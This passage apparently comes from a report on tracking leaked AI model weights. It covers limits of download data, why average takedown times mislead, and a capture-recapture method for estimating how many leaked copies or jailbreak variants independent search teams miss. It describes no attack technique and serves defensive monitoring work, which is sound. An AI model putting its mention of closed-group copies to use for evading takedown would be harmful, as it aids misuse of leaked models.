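Some of these records have to exist before the leak. Hugging Face gave Bhandari and colleagues only running totals, so they began recording the totals daily in September 2024 and could not recover earlier trends. Average takedown times can also mislead. Truong and colleagues found that a constant removal rate fit short delays reasonably well but underestimated how many illegal posts stayed up for very long periods. A few long-lived copies could supply most of a leak's downloads, so using the average for quickly removed copies would overestimate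 δ.

Two teams that search independently can compare their lists to estimate how many copies both have missed, a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 20 copies, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the first team found two-thirds of the second team's copies. If it also found two-thirds of all copies, there are 30, and the teams together found 25 and missed 5. The same method works for jailbreak variants. The estimate will usually be too low, because a copy in a closed group is hard for both teams to find.
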